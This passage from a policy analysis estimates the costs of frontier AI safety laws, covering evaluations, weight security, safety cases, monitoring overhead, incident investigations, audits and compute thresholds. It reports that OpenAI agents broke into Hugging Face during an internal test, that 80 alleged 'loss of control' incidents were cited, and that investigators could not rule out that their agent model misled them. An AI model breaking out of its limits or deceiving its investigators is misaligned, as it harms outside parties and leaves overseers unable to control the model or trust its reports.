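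Running five tests of this size on ten versions of a model would take about $700,000 of computing power at the prices outsiders pay. That is in the same range as The Future Society's staff costs. The developer's own cost would be lower if it had spare chips, but not if the tests displaced paying customers.

A theft indirectly indicates how much computing power outside testers use. An attacker stole an access key from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) said it missed the extra usage partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. The incident doesn't reveal METR's normal spending, but an organization that spent a few thousand dollars a month would have noticed.

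The model's developer had given METR those credits for free. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supply access and tokens. A developer's accounts will therefore show no fee for a METR evaluation, even though it uses METR's staff, the developer's chips and its employees' time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in it METR thanked the staff of all four companies for their work on the report. METR's own inputs included six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, according to a progress report it published in June (METR, 2026).

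Governments also test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An impact analysis should include that team's time as a public cost, even though no developer would report it.

The only available figure for a full year of evaluations is a blogger's guess. In an undated post on the *Apollo Research* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, the blogger puts the yearly budgets of two evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. The blogger then assumes, "for the sake of argument," that OpenAI would have to spend $25 million to replicate their work, and compares this with a training run costing $25 billion or more. The evaluations would add at most 0.1% to the cost of that run, but 5% to the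 cost of a $500 million training program.

### Protecting the weights

The cost of protecting model weights depends mainly on which attackers the developer wants to stop. Encryption, access logs and strict passwords stop many criminals, and a company can use the same systems for all its models. Stopping a foreign intelligence service could require screened staff, specially designed hardware and a purpose-built data center. The developer would have to pay for that construction at every site.

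Developers have published very little about what each step up in security costs, so an estimate has to start from the price of the hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability whose cost figures rest partly on a consultancy's estimates, puts a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. If stronger security added 1% to that, the developer would pay $30 million to $50 million more per cluster, and 10% would add $300 million to $500 million. These percentages are invented, but even the lower one gives more than the $25 million the blogger assumed for a year of evaluations.

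OpenAI has described its security spending without giving figures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI then moved its research into more strongly isolated environments, removed shared services that attackers could exploit and began testing the barriers continuously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reports that many workloads were still on hold in August. Public pressure to show that it took the incident seriously gave OpenAI a reason to emphasize the expense, but it is unlikely to have invented the delays, since they held up its own models.

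OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain a model, whereas weight security is meant to prevent theft. Both rely on isolated networks, limited staff privileges and constant testing, so an analyst who estimates their costs separately will count some of the work twice.

A developer would pay for much of its weight security without any law, because the weights are among its most valuable trade secrets. But the company would bear only part of the harm from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, patients would suffer most of the harm, and the developer has little commercial reason to pay to prevent that. A weight-security rule adds cost to the extent that it requires more protection than the developer's own losses would justify.

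### Reserving compute for safety work

None of the laws in the first section's table requires a developer to set aside a fixed share of its computing power for safety. If one did, the cost would be the value of what those chips would otherwise have produced. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a frontier training program costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. It attributes roughly half to two-thirds of development cost to hardware. Reserving 10% of the chips would therefore cost about 5% to 7% of a development budget, or $25 million to $33 million of a $500 million budget.

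The cost of a percentage rule rises with the developer's budget, even if the extra safety work leads to no new findings. A larger budget wouldn't by itself raise the cost of a legally required fixed set of tests, but those tests could become too weak for a stronger model.

### Safety cases before release

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its model can be used safely for a stated purpose. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer would write one. The developer would state a safety objective, argue that the model meets it, supply the evidence and specify the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer would then assess the document before the developer's leaders or a regulator decide whether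 the model can be released.

Producing the evidence takes most of the work. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example that includes a risk identification report, expert consultations, test results, a report by outside red-teamers and a forecast of how users might improve the model after release. Its safety objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. No test can directly measure a probability that low, so the developer has to argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event. For models that have those abilities, Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate safety reliably, and no one can estimate the cost of the research needed to find out.

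Developers also have to repeat the work. In the sketch, the safety case allows for one year of expected improvements and for additional training that uses up to about a tenth of the original compute. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. A company that keeps training a released model could easily need several.

None of the laws in the table uses the term "safety case", but the FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring one. A licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk below the model's expected benefits, and the developer would have to supply something like a safety case to convince the verifier. If preparing it took the team The Future Society assumed for internal evaluation, five people for 5.3 months, it would cost about €644,000. The staffing is a guess, and the evaluation budget would already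 cover some of the team's work. OpenAI already prepares safety cases voluntarily, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that this and the company's other new requirements slow its releases.

### Filters and monitoring

Filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Monitoring systems watch what the model does over a longer session, especially when it can run code or use the internet. Both use computing power every time the model runs.

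The most useful published figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI noted that the overhead varies considerably between workloads.

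This figure is for OpenAI's internal research, not for customers' chats. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much of its computing power the system monitors. Without that share, nobody outside can calculate the total:

monitoring cost = overhead × share monitored × spending on running models

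If a hypothetical developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models internally, a 20% overhead costs $20 million when the developer monitors a tenth of the activity and $200 million when it monitors everything. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) later shortened the figure to "20% of compute," which would be correct only if OpenAI monitored everything it runs and did no other computing. The overhead can also differ for customer traffic, because a short question about cooking needs much less scrutiny than an agent that works for hours with access to a company's servers.

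Even the lowest of these totals is more than ten times The Future Society's entire estimate for a 10^26 model. No law requires this particular system, but developers must follow their own published frameworks, so monitoring becomes compulsory if a developer commits to it there. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could also recommend more monitoring, and the developer would have to reply in writing. It would be wrong to attribute all of OpenAI's overhead to the law, because OpenAI introduced the system after the Hugging Face break-in.

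### Incident reports

An incident report costs little to write, but investigating the incident can be expensive, and deadlines of 24 or 72 hours require someone qualified to be available at all times. Under OpenAI's monitoring procedure, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees. At The Future Society's rate of €200,000 a year for a legal or operations officer, that is €1 million a year, though staff on call at home would cost less.

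The Hugging Face case shows how much computing power a serious investigation can use. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked on it for six days and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. The Next Web reported that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits because they had AI agents read the records of about 1,200 other agents and more than 70,000 messages. At $3,000 a day per researcher, their combined 18 days of work would cost $54,000. Even if writing the report took them three times as long, computing power would still be most of the cost.

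The total then depends on how many incidents a developer has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that a lawsuit by California's attorney general alleges the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If each of the 80 required an investigation of this size, the total would be about $36 million. A realistic estimate would be far lower, since most incidents are smaller and the laws require a report, not a 91-page inquiry. But the federal bill would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, so the definition of "loss of control" could affect the cost more than the number of hours per report.

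### Yearly and continuous audits

The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses two kinds of outside review. A yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Very large developers also need a licensed verifier to continually judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The audit mostly involves reading records and interviewing staff, while the verifier's review also involves testing models. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments after an incident or a major change.

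The depth of the review determines most of its cost. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels," each providing more confidence in the findings than the last. Brundage heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Level 1 resembles the limited-access external testing that developers already allow (Fortune, 2026). The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and argues that audits should also cover security practices, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions. A broader audit needs more kinds of specialists.

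Auditors don't seem to have published a price for any of these levels, but OpenAI's outside assessments of November 2026 indicate the staffing involved. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study or test AI models. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and that Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. The agreements' financial terms aren't public, but at an assumed rate of $3,000 per person per day and 20 working days a month, Apollo's part would cost $1.44 million.

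An audit under the federal bill would probably cost more, because the bill entitles auditors to all the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. Apollo's assessors will get much less access. They must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees it hasn't pre-approved, and none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for such work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments,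 which a yearly compliance audit would do.

Developers would prefer to decide for themselves how deep an outside assessment goes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate," at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This could save money, since an assessor who checks how the developer ran its tests doesn't have to run them all again, but it would also let the developer decide how closely outsiders examine its work.

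### Are there enough auditors?

A legal duty to hire auditors could create more work than qualified people can do. If a full verification takes four teams the size of Apollo's and happens every six months, each developer would need the equivalent of 16 full-time assessors, and five very large developers would need 80. Even 80 could be hard to hire, because they must understand how developers train frontier models, and the developers themselves offer such people salaries above €400,000.

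Independence rules reduce the number further. Under the federal bill, an auditor and a developer may have no financial interest in each other, and a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. METR takes no fees but relies on free credits, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether these count as a financial interest. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose. According to a press report that Zvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an assessor that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

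The federal bill has several provisions that address the shortage:

- **Start date.** The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement."
- **Subcontracting.** A verifier may hire specialists for parts of an assessment but remains responsible for the result.
- **Immunity.** A licensed verifier can't be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.
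- **Market reports.** The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

The start date helps less than it seems to, because the time limit would start for every very large developer once a single verifier had room for one client, and the rest could still have to queue. The yearly compliance audit doesn't depend on a verifier being available and would be due one year after enactment, although any competent and independent firm could do it without a license. Small specialist groups could be useful as subcontractors, but they would have to meet the same independence rules.

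Immunity probably lowers prices the most, since few insurers would want to cover a small nonprofit against a billion-dollar catastrophe. It also gives a careless verifier less to lose. The bill partly offsets this by having the department revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

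State requirements could lengthen the queue for auditors. Illinois's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for certifying its first independent verification organizations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, reports that a companion California law bars anyone who isn't on a state registry from conducting AI audits, and that Virginia is studying a license of its own. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures. Separate registrations would protect quality, but an auditor would have to pay for each one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators.

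A shortage of auditors affects developers and society differently. If scarcity doubles an auditor's fee from $1.5 million to $3 million for the same hours of work, the developer's compliance cost doubles. But the extra $1.5 million is a transfer to the auditor and uses no additional labor, so a cost-benefit analysis shouldn't count it as a loss to society. The losses to society come from the research the auditors would otherwise have done and from delays in releasing models until an auditor signs off.

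AI agents could do some of the auditors' reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, the investigators warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." The agents ran on an OpenAI model from the same family as the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Replacing people with agents would shorten the queue but might make the audit worse.

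### What developers would do anyway

All of these are gross costs, and the share that a law adds to what a developer would spend anyway differs by requirement. Before SB 53, OpenAI already had a detailed *Preparedness Framework*, and in the 2025 version it promised not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Requiring OpenAI to publish a framework and test its models therefore adds little to its costs. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI only 25% on third-party validation of its analysis of how its models could cause harm, because the company approved that analysis internally. A mandatory outside review would therefore have added more new work for OpenAI than a mandatory framework.

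A ten-year estimate should also allow for the chance that the developer would have dropped a practice without the law. Take the invented company from the first section, which spends $8 million a year on safety testing voluntarily and would have to spend $9 million under the law. If it would have kept testing forever, the law costs it $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years. Now suppose that without the law there is a 10% chance each year that it stops. The expected added cost in year t is

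added cost = R − V × (1 − q)^t

where R is the required spending, V the voluntary spending and q the yearly chance of dropping the practice. Over ten years this comes to about $43 million before discounting, more than four times as much. The law's expected benefit rises as well, so an analyst who uses one baseline for the costs and the other for the benefits will get a meaningless result.

Voluntary commitments can weaken. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access," but two months later they got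 considerably less.

Practices can also become stricter without a law. OpenAI added its monitoring system and paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, and it presents the November assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. If these practices last, the audits in the FRONTIER Act would cost OpenAI less than they would cost a rival without them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September. A company that already pays for outside assessments has less to lose from a rule that makes its competitors pay for them too, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the audits are cheap.

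The baseline also depends on how the law is written. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow whatever framework it publishes, so an ambitious promise can become a legal liability. A cautious company might respond by promising less, which would lower both its compliance cost and the law's benefit. The federal bill would limit this by setting minimum requirements that a developer would have to pay to meet, regardless of what it had promised before.

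## How do compliance costs change after the first years?

A company's compliance cost usually falls after its first year, once it has paid its one-time costs. The industry's total can still rise as the law covers more companies, duties with later start dates take effect, and stronger models need harder tests. Cheaper tools and higher thresholds reduce the total.

A hypothetical law shows how these costs add up. It covers five developers in year 1 and one more each year after that. Each developer pays $6 million in its first year and $3 million in every later year. From year 3, each developer also pays $2 million a year for an audit.

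| Year | Developers | First-year costs ($ million) | Later-year costs | Audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 18 | 14 | 38 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 48 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 39 | 28 | 73 |
| All ten years | | 84 | 243 | 168 | 495 |

The law costs $51 million over two years, $180 million over five and $495 million over ten. Multiplying the two-year total by five gives $255 million, about half the ten-year cost, because the first two years include the cheapest year of the decade and none of the audits, which account for a third of the ten-year total.

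### How many models will cross the thresholds?

Published forecasts count models, not companies. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projects about 10 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It includes only "notable" models, such as those that were state of the art or highly cited.

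The researchers first projected the size of each year's largest training run from the money invested in its chips, the computing power per dollar and the length of the run. On past trends, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. They then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in roughly the historical pattern, with 18% more models each year, and counted how many would exceed each compute threshold. The projected number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

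The largest known runs have since grown more slowly than the trend. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), have numerical estimates above 10^26. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a year later a summary by Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. At the usual growth of about fivefold a year, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by then.

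A shortage of chips explains part of the gap. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. Developers had also found cheaper ways to improve a model after its initial training, and OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for its predecessor's. Josh You didn't expect a new initial training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

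The forecast for 10^26 could still be about right. Developers disclose less than they used to, so larger runs may have gone unreported. The count also depends more on how many models follow the largest one than on the largest one itself. No public count for late 2026 seems to be available to compare with the forecast of 30. The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 seems to be growing quickly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months.

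The number of companies matters more to a cost estimate than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from about a dozen developers. Under the American laws, a company needs one framework and one yearly audit however many models it has, while the release report and its supporting tests recur with each new or substantially modified model. If the number of models grew eightfold between 2027 and 2030 and the number of companies only doubled, the cost of frameworks and audits would roughly double. Epoch AI left forecasting the number of developers to future work, so the example's figure of one new company a year is a guess.

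A fixed compute threshold also becomes cheaper to reach. In 2023, training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier. (The Future Society's figure is much higher because it counts the full price of the chips toward one model.) If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the same run will cost about $7 million in 2033, which many more companies could afford. Most of them would escape the heavier American duties because their revenue is below $500 million, but the EU has no revenue test. The American revenue limit will cover more companies over time, because the Illinois bill doesn't adjust it for inflation. At 2.5% inflation, $500 million in ten years will be worth $391 million in today's money.

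### What counts toward a threshold?

Whether a company exceeds a compute threshold depends on which computation it must count. Developers train many versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting only the complete training of the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the computation used to produce the model, including failed attempts and the training of other models that it learned from.

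Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for its final training run and 5 × 10^25 for versions it abandons. The forum's method counts only the final run, so the total is 6 × 10^25 and the American laws don't apply. The broader method also counts the abandoned versions, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the laws do apply. At the prices in the ten-year example, the developer would then pay $6 million in its first year instead of nothing.

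The same problem affects thresholds based on cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. If a law applied only above a certain cost, developers would have a reason to shift spending to activities that the accounting rules exclude.

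Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude two kinds of compute from their totals. The first is the compute behind open models and data that a developer obtained for free, since it often can't find out how much was used. The second is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting this compute would give a company just below the threshold a reason to skimp on safety. But a lot of safety work also makes a model more useful, so developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemized report that outsiders could audit. Preparing that report would add to compliance costs.

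Both proposals come from interested parties. The forum represents large developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, employed one of the three researchers and funded the other two. The engrossed Illinois bill, a version from before final passage, doesn't settle the dispute. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention abandoned versions.

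Legislators also have to decide whether a law with two thresholds should cover models that exceed either one or only those that exceed both. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could have avoided coverage by keeping either number below its limit. Casper and colleagues prefer covering models that exceed either of two independent thresholds. This makes evasion harder but covers more companies and raises the total cost.

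Outsiders often can't check whether a model's training compute exceeds a law's threshold. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from a model's test scores, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The likely range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, with the American threshold in the middle. Analysts therefore depend on what companies disclose to estimate how many of them a law covers.

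### Will governments raise the thresholds?

If training compute keeps growing at its current pace, a fixed threshold will end up far below the compute used by the strongest models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models did when the report was written. To keep regulating only the few strongest models, legislators would have to raise the threshold repeatedly. In Epoch AI's median forecast, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030, so a single tenfold increase to that level would exempt only about half of the 235 models that would otherwise be covered.

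The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets it do so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, also supports a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it hadn't committed to a change.

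California needs a new statute to change its definition of a large developer. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but in the later version the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so the FRONTIER Act's spending tests could eventually influence the state's definition.

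Casper and colleagues suggest updating thresholds every three to six months. Frequent updates would keep the covered group small, but a training run can take months, and developers want to know which rules will apply before they start one. An analyst can't predict when a legislature will change the threshold, so a ten-year estimate should include at least one case in which it never changes and one in which it does.

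### Duties that start late or become stricter

Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build a compliance program and combine it with their programs for California and New York. The delay could therefore lower the cost as well as postpone it. A company that first qualifies later has only 90 days before its audit duty begins, so it pays for set-up and an audit at almost the same time. In the ten-year example, a developer that enters in year 5 pays $8 million in its first year, while the original five paid $6 million.

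Some duties can become stricter without any change to the law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. When those standards rise, the developer must do more or explain more. A framework can also set several capability thresholds, with stronger safeguards at each one. A company whose models become capable enough to help with biological weapons has to pay for protections that its earlier models didn't need.

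Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example of stricter standards raising costs. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that special quality requirements make up 41% of what builders of nuclear plants pay for steel and 23% of what they pay for concrete. Those percentages don't apply to frontier developers, which buy far fewer standardized parts. Quality requirements could still raise developers' costs in the same way if a verifier demanded documentation for every chip and software tool in a secure data center.

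Costs can also continue after a company retires a model. Illinois developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Storage is cheap, but someone has to be able to find the report and explain it.

By contrast, the fee each developer pays toward the Illinois agency's costs shrinks as more developers register. If the agency cost $2 million a year and didn't need more staff, five developers would pay $400,000 each and fourteen would pay about $143,000 each. Multiplying the $400,000 fee by fourteen would give a total of $5.6 million instead of $2 million.

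### Can AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make much compliance work cheaper, an idea they call *automated compliance*. If AI agents can do more and more of what people do on computers, they can also do more of the compliance tasks done on computers. Agents could test other models, look for weaknesses in them, watch for security incidents, draft transparency reports, train employees and answer a regulator's questions. A forecast that uses today's labor costs for the next ten years would then be too high.

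The two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, which makes their agreement on this point more interesting. Their claim is also limited. They expect costs to fall for a given level of regulation, and they acknowledge that some tasks won't get much cheaper:

- **Physical work.** Software can't guard a data center.
- **Human judgment.** Some red-teaming depends on people inventing attacks themselves.
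- **Fixed waiting periods.** If a law made developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, faster paperwork wouldn't shorten the wait.

Computing power belongs on this list too, because automating a task replaces wages with the cost of running models. The Hugging Face investigation could be larger because it used AI agents, but running them probably cost more than the researchers' time.

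Audits can be only partly automated. An AI agent can compare a developer's records with its framework, but the Illinois audit also requires a lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results. The lead auditor has to check enough of the agent's work to be willing to sign, and this takes longer if the agent runs on a model from the company under audit.

Cheaper testing could also lead regulators to require more of it. If the price of a test fell by half and a verifier responded by asking for twice as many, a cost estimate would show no saving for the developer, even though the public would get more safety for the same money. An analyst who assumes falling prices should therefore state whether the amount of testing stays fixed.

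### Starting a rule only when compliance is cheap

A legislature that expects automation to lower compliance costs might impose an expensive rule now, and the cheaper tools might never be developed. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an *automatability trigger* to avoid this. The legislature would pass the rule, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work for less than a set price.

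Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain dangerous models without authorization. It would cover models trained with more than $10 million of compute that make a person without advanced training 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. At present, human experts have to do much of the testing for this, which a small company may not be able to afford. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed with these properties:

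- It wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless models and misses at most 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every covered company can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per evaluation.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

All the numbers are placeholders, but $10,000 is about a hundredth of the €1.05 million The Future Society estimated for evaluating one model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The trigger would cap the cost for every covered company, whereas compute and revenue thresholds only ensure that the companies paying it are large. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect the prospect of a future market to encourage companies to build the tools. Governments could speed this up by subsidizing computing power or committing in advance to buy the tools.

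The 1% limit on missed models would be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the test would have to catch about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. That many independently trained models with the dangerous ability are unlikely to exist for years. Researchers could create test cases by modifying a few dangerous models, but catching these modified versions wouldn't prove much about whether the test would catch a new model. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the start date would depend on one official's judgment.

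This type of trigger also tends to fire late. Nobody can measure how often a test misses dangerous models until dangerous models exist to try it on. In the meantime, the fine for exporting their weights wouldn't apply, and a law that takes effect later can't recall copies already abroad. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that their trigger could delay a rule until after the danger arrives, and conclude that its appeal depends on whether a legislature worries more about acting too early or too late.

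The argument for waiting is much stronger for paperwork than for weight security, because a regulator can still read quarterly summaries filed two years late, but a company can't undo the theft of a model. A legislature could therefore require weight security and incident reporting immediately and delay the more laborious documentation until a trigger is met. It could also set a date when the documentation rule takes effect even if the trigger hasn't been met, so that slow progress in compliance tools or a reluctant Secretary couldn't postpone it forever.

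O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a second use for such tools, which doesn't require delay. A company that properly used an approved compliance system could face fewer inspections, or courts could presume that it had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. This would reduce legal costs as well as working hours. The regulator would first have to be confident that companies couldn't manipulate the results by giving the system incomplete information, and would need several competing suppliers to keep the price down.

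### Which assumption matters most?

The table adds discounting and falling prices to the ten-year example, with developers paying at the end of each year. In the lower three rows, the $3 million recurring cost falls by 20% a year after year 2, and the $2 million audit cost falls by 20% a year after year 3. The $6 million first-year cost doesn't change.

| Total in $ million | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
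|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices, no discounting | 51.0 | 180.0 | 495.0 |
| Constant prices, 3% discount rate | 48.9 | 163.3 | 411.0 |
| Constant prices, 7% discount rate | 46.4 | 144.4 | 326.6 |
| Falling prices, no discounting | 51.0 | 147.4 | 260.9 |
| Falling prices, 3% discount rate | 48.9 | 134.8 | 224.9 |
| Falling prices, 7% discount rate | 46.4 | 120.3 | 187.5 |

The length of the analysis affects the total more than the price assumption or the discount rate does. Extending the analysis from two years to ten multiplies the undiscounted total by 9.7 if prices stay constant and by 5.1 if they fall. Over ten years, falling prices reduce the total by $234 million, or 47%, while raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% reduces it by $84 million. The price assumption makes no difference in a two-year analysis because prices first fall in year 3.

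The number of companies affects the total cost about as much as the price trend does. The undiscounted ten-year total is $245 million if no company joins the original five, and $745 million if two join each year. Yet estimates often use the current number of companies for every year, as Rinehart did when he divided the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours by 15.

The 20% yearly fall is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. With a 5% yearly fall, the undiscounted total is $414 million, so the saving is about as large as the effect of changing the discount rate. If only half of the recurring and audit work gets 20% cheaper each year, because the other half is physical security, computing power and human judgment, the total is $378 million. If stricter standards raise recurring and audit costs by 10% a year, the total is $728 million. Without evidence on which trend will dominate, an analyst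 should report a range that includes rising costs.

Using the same figures, suppose audit costs fall by 20% a year and a trigger delays audits until each costs less than $1 million. Audits would then start in year 7 instead of year 3. Developers would save $48.6 million before discounting, and 34 fewer yearly audits would take place. The saving depends on audit prices falling on schedule during the four years in which the law doesn't require anyone to buy an audit.

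## How accurate have cost estimates for other safety rules been?

No frontier AI rule has been in force long enough for anyone to compare its estimated cost with what developers spent. Economists have made that comparison for a few dozen older rules, most of them about pollution or workplace hazards. Official estimates were too high more often than too low, but some were far too low. For frontier AI, the causes of the errors matter more than the average error, because a rule can cost less than expected either when companies find a cheaper way to comply or when they don't comply.

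### The record for older rules

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments. Most of the rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The paper counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated range or within 25% of the forecast. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

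The results for cost per unit were different. A unit might be a ton of pollution avoided or a car inspected. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), gives the full counts for 25 rules:

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
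| Reduction in pollution, exposure or traffic | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

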